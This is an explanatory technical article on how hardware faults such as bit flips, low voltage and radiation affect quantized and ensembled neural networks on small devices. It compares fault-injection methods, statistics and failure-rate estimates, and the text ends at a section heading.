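# Fault tolerance of ensembles and low-precision neural networks on constrained hardware

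## Hardware faults, number formats and redundancy on small devices

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label, by multiplying and adding with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the device that later runs the network only reads them. Each layer computes values called activations and passes them to the next layer. Fault tolerance is the extent to which the network still gives the right output when the hardware that stores and computes these numbers malfunctions.

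Quantization and ensembling both change how a bit flip affects a neural network on a small device. Quantization stores weights or activations as low-bit integers, most often 8-bit (INT8), instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). An ensemble runs several networks and merges their outputs, which on a small device usually means several small networks instead of one large one. Engineers mostly quantize to save memory and energy, and build ensembles to improve accuracy.

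Engineers distinguish a fault (the physical or bit-level defect), an error (a wrong value inside the computation) and a failure (a wrong or missing output). A fault need not lead to a failure. Rajappa, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *SMART*, put a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, into a neutron beam while it classified handwritten digits. In twelve hours, 11 of 1,892 test runs of the unprotected network contained wrong numbers, and in none of them did a predicted digit change. (They had no data on crashes or hangs, so missing outputs do not appear in that count.)

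### One device and its limits

The Kria K26 is a 77 by 60 millimetre computing module for smart cameras and factory vision. AMD's *Kria K26 System-on-Module Commercial* lists a price of 325 dollars, a typical power draw of 7.5 watts and a maximum of 15. The module has four Arm Cortex-A53 processor cores and an FPGA, a chip whose circuit depends on stored configuration bits that engineers can change after manufacture. Its 4 GB of main memory has no error-correcting code, so if a bit flips there, the memory neither repairs nor reports it. Ma and Bloom (2026) note in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that the commercial memory used on small satellites typically has no such code either.

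For a network of a few million weights, the K26's 26.6 Mbit of fast on-chip memory is a tighter limit than its four gigabytes of main memory, because fetching weights that do not fit on the chip takes time and energy. On-chip storage also uses a lot of power. In *Understanding the Impact of Precision Quantization on the Accuracy and Energy*, Hashemi, Anthony and colleagues (2016) synthesized a small accelerator at several precisions and found that its memory buffers took 75 to 93% of the power.

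Deadlines also constrain the design, because a correct answer that arrives late counts as a missing one. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose control network runs on an entry-level NVIDIA Jetson board. The controller needs a new prediction about every 100 ms. The FP32 network took 114 ms on average and missed that deadline, while the INT8 version took 12.65 ms. This comparison overstates the benefit of INT8, because the FP32 version ran in ordinary PyTorch and the INT8 version ran as a compiled engine. A compiled 16-bit floating-point version took 17.93 ms.

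Manufacturers can build chips that resist radiation, with three copies of each critical circuit, but Ma and Bloom point out that this requires custom silicon. That is too expensive for a buyer who has chosen 325-dollar modules.

### Where faults come from

Energetic particles are the best-known cause of bit flips. *ITHICA* (2026) describes how a neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, frees charge in the silicon, and how that charge collects at a transistor and flips the state of the circuit. A strike that flips one stored bit is called a single-event upset, and one that flips several neighbouring bits is called a multi-bit upset. Multi-bit upsets become more of a concern as memory cells shrink and sit closer together.

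*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites a probability of $1.33 \times 10^{-24}$ per nanosecond that terrestrial neutrons flip a given bit of SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, or about $3.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per bit per month. It also cites an estimate that a network of more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month. These figures do not fit together well, because ten million 32-bit parameters at the per-bit rate would collect about 1.1 flips a month, roughly ten times as many as a 10% chance implies. A fault rate is therefore a rough guide at best when given without the chip, altitude and type of memory.

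Low supply voltage causes faults, but designers partly choose it because it saves energy. It leaves less margin between a stored 0 and a stored 1, and SRAM cells then fail to accept a write or lose their value during a read. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues list both as major SRAM failures and link them to miniaturization and low-voltage operation. *AFarePart* (2025) adds voltage noise and timing violations, where a signal arrives too late for the clock and the circuit captures the wrong value.

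Heat and ageing act more slowly and do not always corrupt data. According to *SLOTH* (2025), worn transistors and local hotspots tend to slow an accelerator core, while brief drops in voltage can throttle the links between cores. On a device with a deadline, these delays can cause a failure even when every bit is correct. Chip designers include voltage and speed margins to allow for ageing, and an operator who lowers the voltage to save energy reduces those same margins.

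Manufacturing defects differ from one chip to the next, but *ITHICA* notes that design bugs affect most or all chips in a batch. Such a bug can defeat redundancy by making three identical chips fail in the same way at the same moment. Main memory is also vulnerable to RowHammer, in which repeated access to one row flips bits in nearby rows. Attackers can trigger these flips deliberately.

### How long a fault lasts and where it strikes

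A transient fault does not damage the hardware. An error in an activation disappears with the next input, but a flipped bit in a stored weight remains until something rewrites it, so these errors can accumulate. *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020) describes this effect in networks with one-bit weights on an FPGA and injects between 1 and 100 bit flips to simulate the accumulation. Accumulated faults are the main concern for a device that runs for months without a restart.

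A permanent fault is physical damage or a manufacturing defect. Engineers usually model it as a bit stuck at 0 or 1, whatever the circuit tries to write. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) compared permanent and transient faults on a hardware description of an accelerator. Permanent faults did more harm because they acted in every clock cycle of the computation, while each transient fault acted in only one. Bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0, probably because small values consist mostly of zeros, so a bit stuck at 0 often changes nothing.

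The place of the fault matters as much as its duration:

- Weights sit in memory for the whole life of the device, which gives particles the longest time to hit them.
- Activations exist for a fraction of a second, but noisy connections and voltage dips can corrupt them on the way from one layer to the next.
- Arithmetic circuits multiply and add. A damaged multiplier corrupts every product that passes through it, whichever weight is involved.
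- Control logic decides what runs when. A fault there can crash or hang the device, or send the wrong data to the right circuit.
- Configuration memory, on an FPGA, defines the circuit. A flip there can turn a multiplier into something else until the device reloads its configuration.

*FAT* (2020) traces these paths through FINN, an open-source family of FPGA accelerators for quantized networks. A faulty bit in the input, weight memory, multiplier or adder tree will most likely corrupt the accumulator, which holds the running sum for one neuron. A fault in the comparators, or in the memory that holds their thresholds, changes the output directly. Both kinds of fault produce a wrong activation unless something later masks them. The schedule determines how much of the network is affected. A broken processing element affects one layer in a "dataflow" design, where each layer has its own array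 of elements, but can affect every layer in a "loopback" design, where the layers run in turn on a shared array.

Research on fault tolerance covers hardware components and fault types very unevenly. The 2020 survey of one-bit networks leaves out arithmetic and control logic on the grounds that they are less sensitive to particles, *AFarePart* leaves out permanent defects, and Ma and Bloom inject faults only into stored weights and biases (the constants a layer adds to its sums). Most claims about how well a network tolerates faults concern flipped bits in weight memory. They may well be right for those faults, but they are little help in predicting what happens when a controller hangs.

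### FP32 and INT8, bit by bit

An FP32 number has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode an integer $e$, and 23 fraction bits that encode an integer $f$. Apart from a few reserved exponent codes (for zero, infinity and the like), its value is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right).$$

In 32-bit floating point, the weight 0.15625, which equals $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$, has a sign bit of 0, exponent bits 01111100 (124), and fraction bits 01 followed by 21 zeros. The exponent gives the format a range from far below $10^{-30}$ to above $10^{38}$, but trained weights use very little of it.

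An INT8 number has eight bits and no exponent. In the usual encoding, two's complement, the top bit counts as $-128$ and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the integer $q$ runs from $-128$ to 127. Two shared numbers, the scale $S$ and the zero-point $Z$, turn it back into a real value:

$$w \approx S\,(q - Z).$$

The zero-point for weights is commonly 0. *SANAI* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which sets $S$ for each output channel (the group of weights that produces one output of a layer) to the channel's largest absolute weight divided by 127. It then divides each weight $w$ in the channel by $S$, rounds the result, and clips it to the permitted range. If the largest absolute weight in a channel is 0.635, then $S = 0.005$, and the weight 0.15625 becomes 31.25, which rounds to 31, or 00011111 in bits. Multiplying 31 by $S$ gives 0.155. The rounding error is at most half a step,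 here 0.0025.

The zero-point is useful when values are asymmetric around zero, as activations often are. If a layer's activations run from 0 to 6, a scale of $6/255$ and a zero-point of $-128$ spread all 256 codes over that interval. With a zero-point of 0, the negative codes would be unused.

During inference the device multiplies 8-bit integers and sums the products exactly in a 32-bit accumulator. It then rescales and rounds the sum to produce the 8-bit input of the next layer. The scales are also stored in memory. A particle seldom hits one because there are few of them, but each applies to a whole channel or layer. Ma and Bloom assume the scales are protected and don't simulate strikes on them. A single flipped bit changes a weight by very different amounts in FP32 and INT8, and much of the argument about low precision starts from that difference.

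### Ensembles, TMR, ECC and scrubbing

An ensemble consists of several networks, called members, and a combiner that merges their outputs. The combiner may average the members' probabilities for each class or take a majority vote. Engineers train the members from different starting points, on different data or with different architectures, so the members tend to make different mistakes. If the combiner fails, the ensemble's output is unreliable even when the members agree.

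Triple modular redundancy (TMR) takes a majority vote over the outputs of three identical copies. If the voter works and each copy fails independently with probability $p$, at least two fail with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or about 0.0003 for $p = 0.01$. A shared power supply or design bug can make the copies fail together, and then the formula no longer holds. Identical copies also share every mistake the network makes on an undamaged device, so voting doesn't correct a misread road sign. According to Ma and Bloom, hardware TMR takes more than three times the area and power. A version that needs less hardware, which Rajappa and colleagues also tested, runs one program three times in a row on one processor and votes on the results. This triples the running time, and if all three runs read the same stored weights, a bit flip in those weights affects every run.

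Quantization can make two working processors disagree, which complicates redundancy checks that compare their outputs. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one image classifier with fixed scales on pairs of different processors. The predictions agreed on all 1,000 test images in FP32, but on only 958 to 965 in INT8 whenever the two processors used different integer routines, because those routines round differently after the exact sum. A checker that compares INT8 predictions from two such processors would therefore raise a false alarm on about 4% of images.

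Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with each word. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data bits contains an even or odd number of ones. When the word is read, the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit. The common scheme, SECDED, corrects one flip per word and detects two. It typically adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, an eighth more memory. SECDED cannot correct multiple flips in the same word, and Ma and Bloom assume in their simulations that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit. Interleaving reduces this problem by placing the bits of one word far apart, so that a burst flips one bit in each of several words and the code can correct them all.

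Scrubbing periodically rewrites memory from a clean copy, often called the golden copy, so that bit flips do not accumulate. On an FPGA, it can cover the configuration memory as well as the weights. It complements ECC by removing single flips before a second one occurs in the same word. It cannot repair a stuck bit, and the network runs with any flips that occur between scrubs until the next one. The golden copy must be stored somewhere safer than the memory it repairs.

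### Five million weights

A network with 5 million weights takes 160 Mbit (20 megabytes) in FP32 and 40 Mbit in INT8. Three INT8 networks take 120 Mbit, so a designer can replace one FP32 network with three quantized ones and still free a quarter of the memory. The quantization scales add well under 1% in a typical network. The K26's 26.6 Mbit of fast memory is too small for even one INT8 network, but it could hold a 4-bit version, which takes 20 Mbit.

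This exchange looks best for memory. Shin timed ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on four processors with the same software. On a Raspberry Pi 5, INT8 cut the time per image from 145 to 79 ms, a speedup of 1.83. On two processors that lack a dot-product instruction for 8-bit integers, INT8 was 1.65 to 1.76 times slower than FP32. One of these was a Cortex-A53, the core type in the K26, so any speedup on that module would probably have to come from the FPGA. Shin tested one unit of each device, mostly in single runs, but the change from faster to slower is too large to be noise.

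*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports energy figures for a fruit detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. With compiled engines, the detector used about 0.29 joules per image in FP32 and between 0.14 and 0.15 in INT8. Running it in 16-bit floating point achieved most of that saving, at about 0.17 joules, and was as fast as INT8 with much less loss of accuracy.

| | One FP32 network | One INT8 network | Three INT8 networks in turn |
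|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for 5 million weights | 160 Mbit | 40 Mbit | 120 Mbit |
| Expected flips per month at the SRAM rate above | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Time per image, ResNet-50 on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 145 ms | 79 ms | 237 ms |
| Energy per image, mango detector on a Jetson | 0.29 J | 0.14 J | 0.43 J |

The last column triples the one before it, which slightly overstates time and energy because the three members can share image preparation. Three full-sized INT8 networks use less memory than one FP32 network but take roughly 50% more time and energy. An ensemble that has to meet the original deadline needs smaller members or hardware that runs them in parallel.

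Other measurements also show savings, but the amounts differ. *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025) reports that INT8 shrank a detector from 22.5 to 6.4 MB and cut the power draw of a Raspberry Pi 5 from 7.13 to 4.00 watts, though the power figures come from meter readings on single still images. The savings are larger on dedicated circuits. In the design by Hashemi and colleagues, 8-bit fixed-point numbers cut power by 84% and area by 80% compared with FP32, excluding main memory.

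Researchers disagree about how low precision affects fault tolerance. Some hold that it protects a network, because a flipped bit in a short integer can change a weight by only a limited amount. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) takes this idea to its limit with one-bit weights, where the error is always the same size. Others argue that quantized networks remain fragile, since a few badly placed flips can still ruin them. Designers also disagree about how to use the memory that quantization frees. Some argue that several varied networks make better use of it than identical copies do, and others that protecting a single network takes fewer resources than either.

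## How fault tolerance is measured

Engineers measure fault tolerance mainly by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults, in simulation or on a device, and recording the effect on the output. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) compare two studies of accuracy against the bit error rate (BER), the probability that any one stored bit flips. Accuracy dropped sharply at a BER of $10^{-7}$ in one study but began to drop only above $10^{-5}$ in the other. Huang and colleagues consider both results correct and attribute the gap mainly to different quantization settings. If a layer's 8-bit codes cover twice the range, flipping a given bit changes the value by twice as much.

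### One campaign, step by step

Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested an FPGA running a binary neural network, whose weights and activations take one bit each. The network classifies handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. They first chose a fault model, which is a description of what can go wrong, where, and for how long. Theirs was a single flipped bit in the configuration memory that is present from before the network starts processing an image until it produces a result. This is the worst case but a realistic one, because a classification takes only 235 clock cycles and scrubbing takes far longer to repair a flipped bit.

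Measured fault tolerance can depend on the choice of fault model, because tests that inject only brief bit flips don't show the effect of permanent faults. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes a simulated accelerator with bits permanently stuck inside some of its multiply-and-add units. Four faulty units, about 0.005% of the total, cut accuracy on a speech task from 74.13% to 39.69%.

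The second step is to sample locations. The digit reader's circuit occupies 10.2 million configuration bits, and the manufacturer's software lists 1.94 million of them as essential, meaning that flipping one is likely to produce a wrong output. Souvatzoglou and colleagues injected 194,031 faults, covering about a tenth of the essential bits, and most did not produce a wrong output.

For each fault, the researchers loaded a test image, flipped the bit, started the network and compared its output with the fault-free output (the "golden output"). If the network gave no output within a time limit, they recorded a crash. After a wrong output or a crash, they reloaded the whole FPGA so that leftover damage could not affect the next test. Otherwise, they only repaired the bit.

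| Result | Meaning | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output is identical | about 93.6% |
| Tolerable | Some output numbers change, but the digit stays the same | about 5% |
| Critical | The digit changes | about 0.2% |
| Crash | No answer arrives in time | about 1.2% |

Tolerable and critical faults both count as silent data corruption, because the output changes without any warning. Crashes outnumbered changed digits six to one. Scaling up to all the essential bits gives roughly 3,900 that would change the digit if flipped and 23,000 that would stop the network. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would therefore miss most of the failures.

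The golden output is the network's own fault-free answer, which may be wrong. A bit flip that corrects a misread digit therefore counts as critical, although it counts as an improvement in campaigns that report accuracy. The difference can matter for a network that is right 70% of the time but hardly matters at 99%.

Measured fault tolerance also depends on the test images. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, injected random bit flips while two networks processed different images, and measured the loss of accuracy for each image. The flips greatly reduced accuracy on some images and barely affected it on others. Testing only on the less sensitive images will therefore overestimate a network's fault tolerance.

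### Where the fault enters

Researchers introduce faults at several levels, and each level leaves something out.

| Level | What the engineer disturbs | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Weights and activations, as software variables | Memory layout, hardware registers, control logic |
| Compiled program on the target processor | Bits at their real memory addresses | Most of the processor's internal circuits |
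| Register-level simulation | Any simulated register, at any clock cycle | How often real faults occur; often the rest of the chip |
| FPGA configuration memory | The bits that define the circuit | How often real faults occur; faults in ordinary data memory |
| Reduced voltage | The supply to a real chip | Control over which bits fail; particle strikes |
| Particle beam | The whole exposed chip | The path from the strike to the wrong output |

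Framework-level injection is quick and needs no hardware, so engineers can use it before they have chosen a chip. It also requires strong assumptions. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes a PyTorch tool that reproduces the integer arithmetic of a quantized accelerator, but the tool does not model multi-bit upsets and assumes that the hardware protects the control logic.

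Register-level simulation uses the chip designer's description of the circuit (RTL, for register-transfer level), which specifies what every register holds after each clock cycle. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compared it with software flips on ten INT8 image classifiers. The simulated hardware was a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. On average, 2.98% of the software flips were critical, compared with 0.55% of the register flips. The software estimate was too high by a factor of 1.6 for one network and about 11 for another, so no single correction factor would correct the estimates for all the networks.

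Most of this gap comes from masking in the hardware. If a flip hits a weight just before the array multiplies it by a zero activation, the product is still zero. However, some register faults do more damage than any software flip. Each unit in this array has a control bit that makes it take over the running sum of the unit above. A fault that sets this bit at the wrong moment corrupts the unit and every unit below it in the column, and a tool that only flips stored weights cannot reproduce that.

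The usual objection to register-level simulation is that it is slow. Simulating the whole chip for just the first layer of ResNet-50 took an hour and 16 minutes, while simulating only the array took about 6 seconds. Tonetto and colleagues simulate even less, only the small block of the multiplication that contains the fault, and leave the rest to PyTorch. Their campaigns took on average just 6% longer than software injection. However, they test faults only in the array, not in the memories, processor core or connections around it.

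Those surroundings can cause many of the failures. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a survey that found software-level injection cannot reveal some failures of execution flow. It also cites an accelerator study in which stalls, timeouts and early terminations outnumbered losses of accuracy.

Engineers can also build faults into a working circuit. The 8-bit accelerator in *Late Breaking Result* (2025) runs on an FPGA and can force a wrong value into chosen multipliers. Adding a fixed fault required 18 extra lookup tables, the small logic blocks of an FPGA. The design ran ResNet-18 at 4.9 times the speed of one thread on an embedded Arm core.

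### Inside an accelerator pipeline

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) used register-level simulation in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* to find which parts of an accelerator most need protection. Their systolic array uses standard INT8 arithmetic, with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. For each image, they ran the network once without a fault, then repeatedly, each time flipping one random register bit at a random clock cycle.

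The accumulators, which collect the 32-bit sums below the array, were the most vulnerable registers:

| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that a register flip is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network), handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 70.8% | about 30% |

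Jonckers and colleagues give two reasons why the 8-bit registers contributed little compared with the 32-bit accumulators. A flip in the high bits of a 32-bit sum can add a very large error, while an 8-bit register limits the size of any error. An accumulator also holds its sum for many clock cycles, so a particle has more time to hit it. A network with INT8 weights therefore still depends on wide registers, which the short weights do not protect.

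Jonckers and colleagues think the second LeNet's lower accuracy is the more probable cause of the tenfold rise from digits to photographs, since a small error can change a low-confidence prediction. That is plausible, but the task and the accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The percentages also apply only to flips that have already hit the register in question. An accelerator has far fewer accumulator bits than weight bits, so a 25% chance that an accumulator flip is critical does not mean that a quarter of all upsets are critical.

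### SPINE: flips that accumulate in a running program

In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) inject bit flips into a compiled program on its target processor, an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller. Their tool uses a debugger to flip one random bit in the stored weights of one layer, then runs every test image and compares the outputs with the fault-free ones. If all the outputs match, the tool leaves the flip in place and adds another. Once an output differs, it logs the accumulated flips, reloads clean weights and starts again, until the layer has reached 100 misclassifications. The aim is to learn how many flips each layer can tolerate, and therefore which layers a satellite should reload most often.

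They tested three very small networks that sort satellite images into six types of land cover. One has 840 weights in two layers, and the others have 3,744 weights each, in four and three layers. Their accuracy ranges from 97.99% to 99.27%. Each network came in three forms, which makes nine configurations:

- 8-bit weights, one per byte
- packed 4-bit weights, two per byte
- unpacked 4-bit weights, one per byte, with half of each byte unused

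Layers near the input were the most vulnerable, and packed networks gave a wrong answer after fewer bit flips than unpacked ones. Guimarães and colleagues conclude that packing severely degrades reliability, because flips in the unused bits of the unpacked form do no harm. This is right per flip, but the unpacked network has twice as many bits, so flips occur in it twice as often. If flips in the unused half did no harm at all, the unpacked network would tolerate twice as many flips and still fail as often per hour as the packed one.

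Flips in low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, which is surprising because a flip in the top bit changes an 8-bit weight the most. According to Guimarães and colleagues, flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights and in the unused half of unpacked bytes tended to crash the program instead. They count these crashes as safe because the system can detect them. But a crash still leaves the device without an output, so on a satellite that needs outputs on time, the unpacked layout could be worse than the packed one.

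SPINE's count of tolerated flips also depends on the test set, because a run ends as soon as the answer on any image changes. Adding images would therefore lower the measured tolerance of the same network. Still, the experiment uses the real memory layout and lets flips accumulate as they would between reloads, while most framework-level campaigns do neither.

### Low voltage and particle beams

Lowering a chip's supply voltage produces real faults. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports measurements on FPGA memory blocks with a normal supply of 1 volt. Bits began to flip only below a certain voltage, and the fault rate then rose exponentially as the voltage dropped further, until the chip stopped working. Just before that point, one board had 652 faults per Mbit, a BER of roughly $6 \times 10^{-4}$. Two samples of another board had 254 and 60 faults per Mbit, so even boards of the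 same model can differ by a factor of four.

These faults also cluster. In *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (2020), 1.8% of the memory blocks on one board contained more than 90% of the faults. Campaigns at a fixed BER usually give every bit the same chance of flipping, so they model this chip poorly. A designer who has mapped the weak blocks can keep weights out of them. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020) reports that timing faults at low voltage can also reduce accuracy or crash the system. For this reason it favours tests on real hardware, although these take more engineering work and their results apply only to the device tested.

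Of the test methods, a particle beam comes closest to natural radiation. For *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed graphics processors running image classifiers and object detectors to a neutron beam. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the sea-level flux of 13 per square centimetre per hour. Even so, fewer than one run in a thousand contained an error, so two strikes were unlikely to hit the same run. A software watchdog restarted hung programs, and a remote power switch restarted hung computers. In every configuration, crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent data corruption.

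Beam tests show only the final output, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also injected faults in software to work out what had happened inside. Single-bit flips in the results of instructions were far too mild to reproduce the beam result. A realistic mix of faults, including some that corrupted a whole group of 32 threads at once, came close to it, producing 3.5 times as many critical faults as the single-bit flips in 16-bit floating point (FP16) and 8.7 times as many in FP32. However, they injected these faults only on video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

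Tonetto and colleagues found that simulating bit flips in software overestimates critical faults, while Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that it underestimates them. Both can be right, because the method has two opposing errors. It overestimates critical faults by skipping the stage at which hardware masks many faults, and it underestimates them by changing only one value per flip, when a strike on a scheduler or control circuit can change dozens. Which error is larger depends on the chip. Framework-level results are most trustworthy for flips in stored weights, where the simulated and physical faults are nearly the same.

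Researchers can also use a beam to calibrate fault injection. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) irradiated an FPGA running a small spiking network, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses. They counted 492 flips in the weight memory and divided by the fluence, about 118 billion neutrons per square centimetre. This gave the memory's cross-section, about $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ square centimetres, which can be multiplied by any neutron flux to get the expected rate of flips. Only 3.9% of the bits mattered, because the network used a small part of the memory. The researchers then simulated long exposures at the measured rate.

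Even with a correct flip rate, the simulated accuracy mostly declined gradually, while two of six four-hour runs in the beam had large, sudden drops. Nijsink and colleagues suspect faults outside the weight memory, which their simulation did not include. They ran the long beam tests only on a version that keeps learning as it operates, so a fault that disrupted the learning could also have caused the drops.

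### How many injections are enough

A network with 5 million INT8 weights has 40 million bits, and testing each one on many images is rarely practical. Researchers therefore inject a random sample. For a population of $N$ possible faults, the number of injections needed is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{e^2\,(N-1)}{t^2\,p(1-p)}},$$

where $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%) and $p$ is the expected share of critical faults. Since $p$ is unknown in advance, researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a very large population the formula reduces to

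$$n \approx \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}604.$$

About 9,604 injections give a margin of error of plus or minus 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, and the 40-million-bit network needs only two fewer. At 99% confidence, the same margin requires about 16,600. Souvatzoglou and colleagues repeated their campaign with roughly 16,000 injections and got much the same results as with 194,031, both overall and for each layer. With a 5-point margin, some layers' results changed noticeably.

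A margin of 1 percentage point is very loose for rare events. If an estimated 0.2% of faults are critical, that margin allows anything from zero to six times the estimate. The true uncertainty is smaller because $p$ is far from 0.5. With 9,604 injections it is about 0.09 points, which is still almost half of the estimate. Estimating a rate of 0.2% to within a tenth of its value takes about 192,000 injections, close to the size of the larger FPGA campaign.

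When a campaign finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Rajappa and colleagues put a Raspberry Pi in a neutron beam and saw no digit change in 1,892 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 0.16% per run. Only 11 of those runs contained a corrupted number. The approximation is rough for so small a sample, but the exact calculation allows up to 24% of such corruptions to change the digit. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the network tolerates errors.

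Both calculations assume independent trials. Testing a hundred flips on 10,000 images each gives a million runs but only a hundred samples of where a fault can occur. SPINE's trials are not independent either, because its flips accumulate and each result depends on the earlier flips. Guimarães and colleagues use the sample-size formula to estimate their margins, but those margins can only be approximate.

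Carefully choosing which faults to inject can reduce the work of fault injection. Flipping the same bit can change one FP32 value greatly and another very little. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the values for each layer and bit position into intervals where a flip has a similar numerical effect. An interval gets more injections if its values are common and if the outcome of a flip there is hard to predict. The method then weights each interval's failure rate by how often its values occur.

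On a small image classifier with 9.4 million possible activation faults, Bires and colleagues' method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an established sampling method. The classifier was small enough to test every fault, and the new estimates stayed within the 1-point target. These results have so far been shown only for FP32. The savings may well be smaller for INT8, where flipping a given bit always changes the stored integer by the same amount.

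### From critical fraction to failure rate

Injection measures the critical fraction, the share of faults that change the decision. A buyer wants to know how often the device will fail. The two are linked by

$$\lambda = r \times B \times c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the device failure rate per hour, $r$ the raw upset rate per bit per hour, $B$ the number of bits and $c$ the critical fraction. Multiplying $\lambda$ by a billion gives the rate in FIT (failures in time), the unit in which safety standards set hardware targets. A device with several kinds of memory needs one such product for each, added together, and crashes need a term of their own.

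The raw upset rate can affect the estimated failure rate as much as the network does. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an SRAM figure equivalent to about $4.8 \times 10^{-12}$ flips per bit per hour. The cross-section that Nijsink and colleagues measured gives about $2.1 \times 10^{-13}$ at the sea-level flux, which is about 23 times lower. If 0.2% of flips are critical, a network with 40 million weight bits has a failure rate of about 380 FIT at the first rate and 17 FIT at the second.

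The bits counted in $B$ must also be the ones the campaign sampled. Souvatzoglou and colleagues found that 0.2% of faults in the essential configuration bits were critical, or 0.04% across all configuration bits. Either percentage gives the right failure rate when used with its own bit count, but using it with the other count makes the rate wrong by a factor of five.

For the same reason, different measures can rank two designs in opposite order. Suppose that design A is one INT8 network in on-chip memory. Design B combines three such networks, which makes each flip less harmful, but they do not fit on the chip and have to use a memory with twice the upset rate. The numbers are invented:

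| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 40 million | 120 million |
| Critical fraction | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Decisions changed at a BER of $10^{-6}$ | about 8% | about 6% |
| Raw upset rate per bit per hour | $1 \times 10^{-12}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Failure rate | 80 FIT | 120 FIT |

Design B is four times better than design A per bit flip. At a fixed bit error rate (BER), it has three times as many flips but still loses less accuracy. However, it fails 50% more often per hour of operation because the bits in its memory flip more often than those in design A's. A comparison at a fixed BER hides this difference because it gives every bit the same chance of flipping. A design that lowers its supply voltage to save energy can have the same problem.

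Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that fault injection and beam testing ranked the FP16 and FP32 versions of an object detector in opposite orders. When they injected single-bit flips, 9.3% affected the output in FP16 and 2.9% in FP32. In a neutron beam, however, the FP16 version had the lower rate of silent data corruption, probably because it used less of the chip and so fewer neutrons hit the parts in use.

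For stored weights, the critical fraction also depends on how long a flip lasts. A flip that changes the decision on one image in 500 will look harmless in most single-image tests. But a camera that processes ten images a second will, on average, process such an image within a minute, and it will keep making the same kind of mistake until something rewrites the weight.

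## The case that lower precision makes networks more tolerant of faults

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Alan Bacellar and colleagues argue that lower precision makes networks more tolerant of faults. Engineers had some reason to expect FP32 to tolerate faults best, since more bits seem to offer more redundancy. But in the experiments the paper starts from, networks with one-bit weights stayed accurate at bit error rates that made full-precision networks useless, and the paper tries to explain why.

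Bacellar and colleagues treat fault tolerance as a property of how a network stores and combines its numbers. Earlier researchers proposed that training leads quantized networks to weights where small changes hardly affect accuracy. Bacellar and colleagues object that this may hold on one dataset and fail on another. Their own theory, which uses no data, predicts that networks tolerate faults better with fewer bits per weight, fewer active connections, activations with a limited range, and fewer layers.

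The theory covers only flips in stored parameters and assumes every bit flips independently with probability $p$, the BER. This assumption suits isolated particle strikes, or memory in which interleaving spreads a burst over many weights. Bacellar and colleagues warn that clustered faults could do more damage than their formulas predict. The formulas also leave out the 32-bit accumulators, which Jonckers and colleagues found to be the most vulnerable registers in an INT8 accelerator.

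### Integer weights

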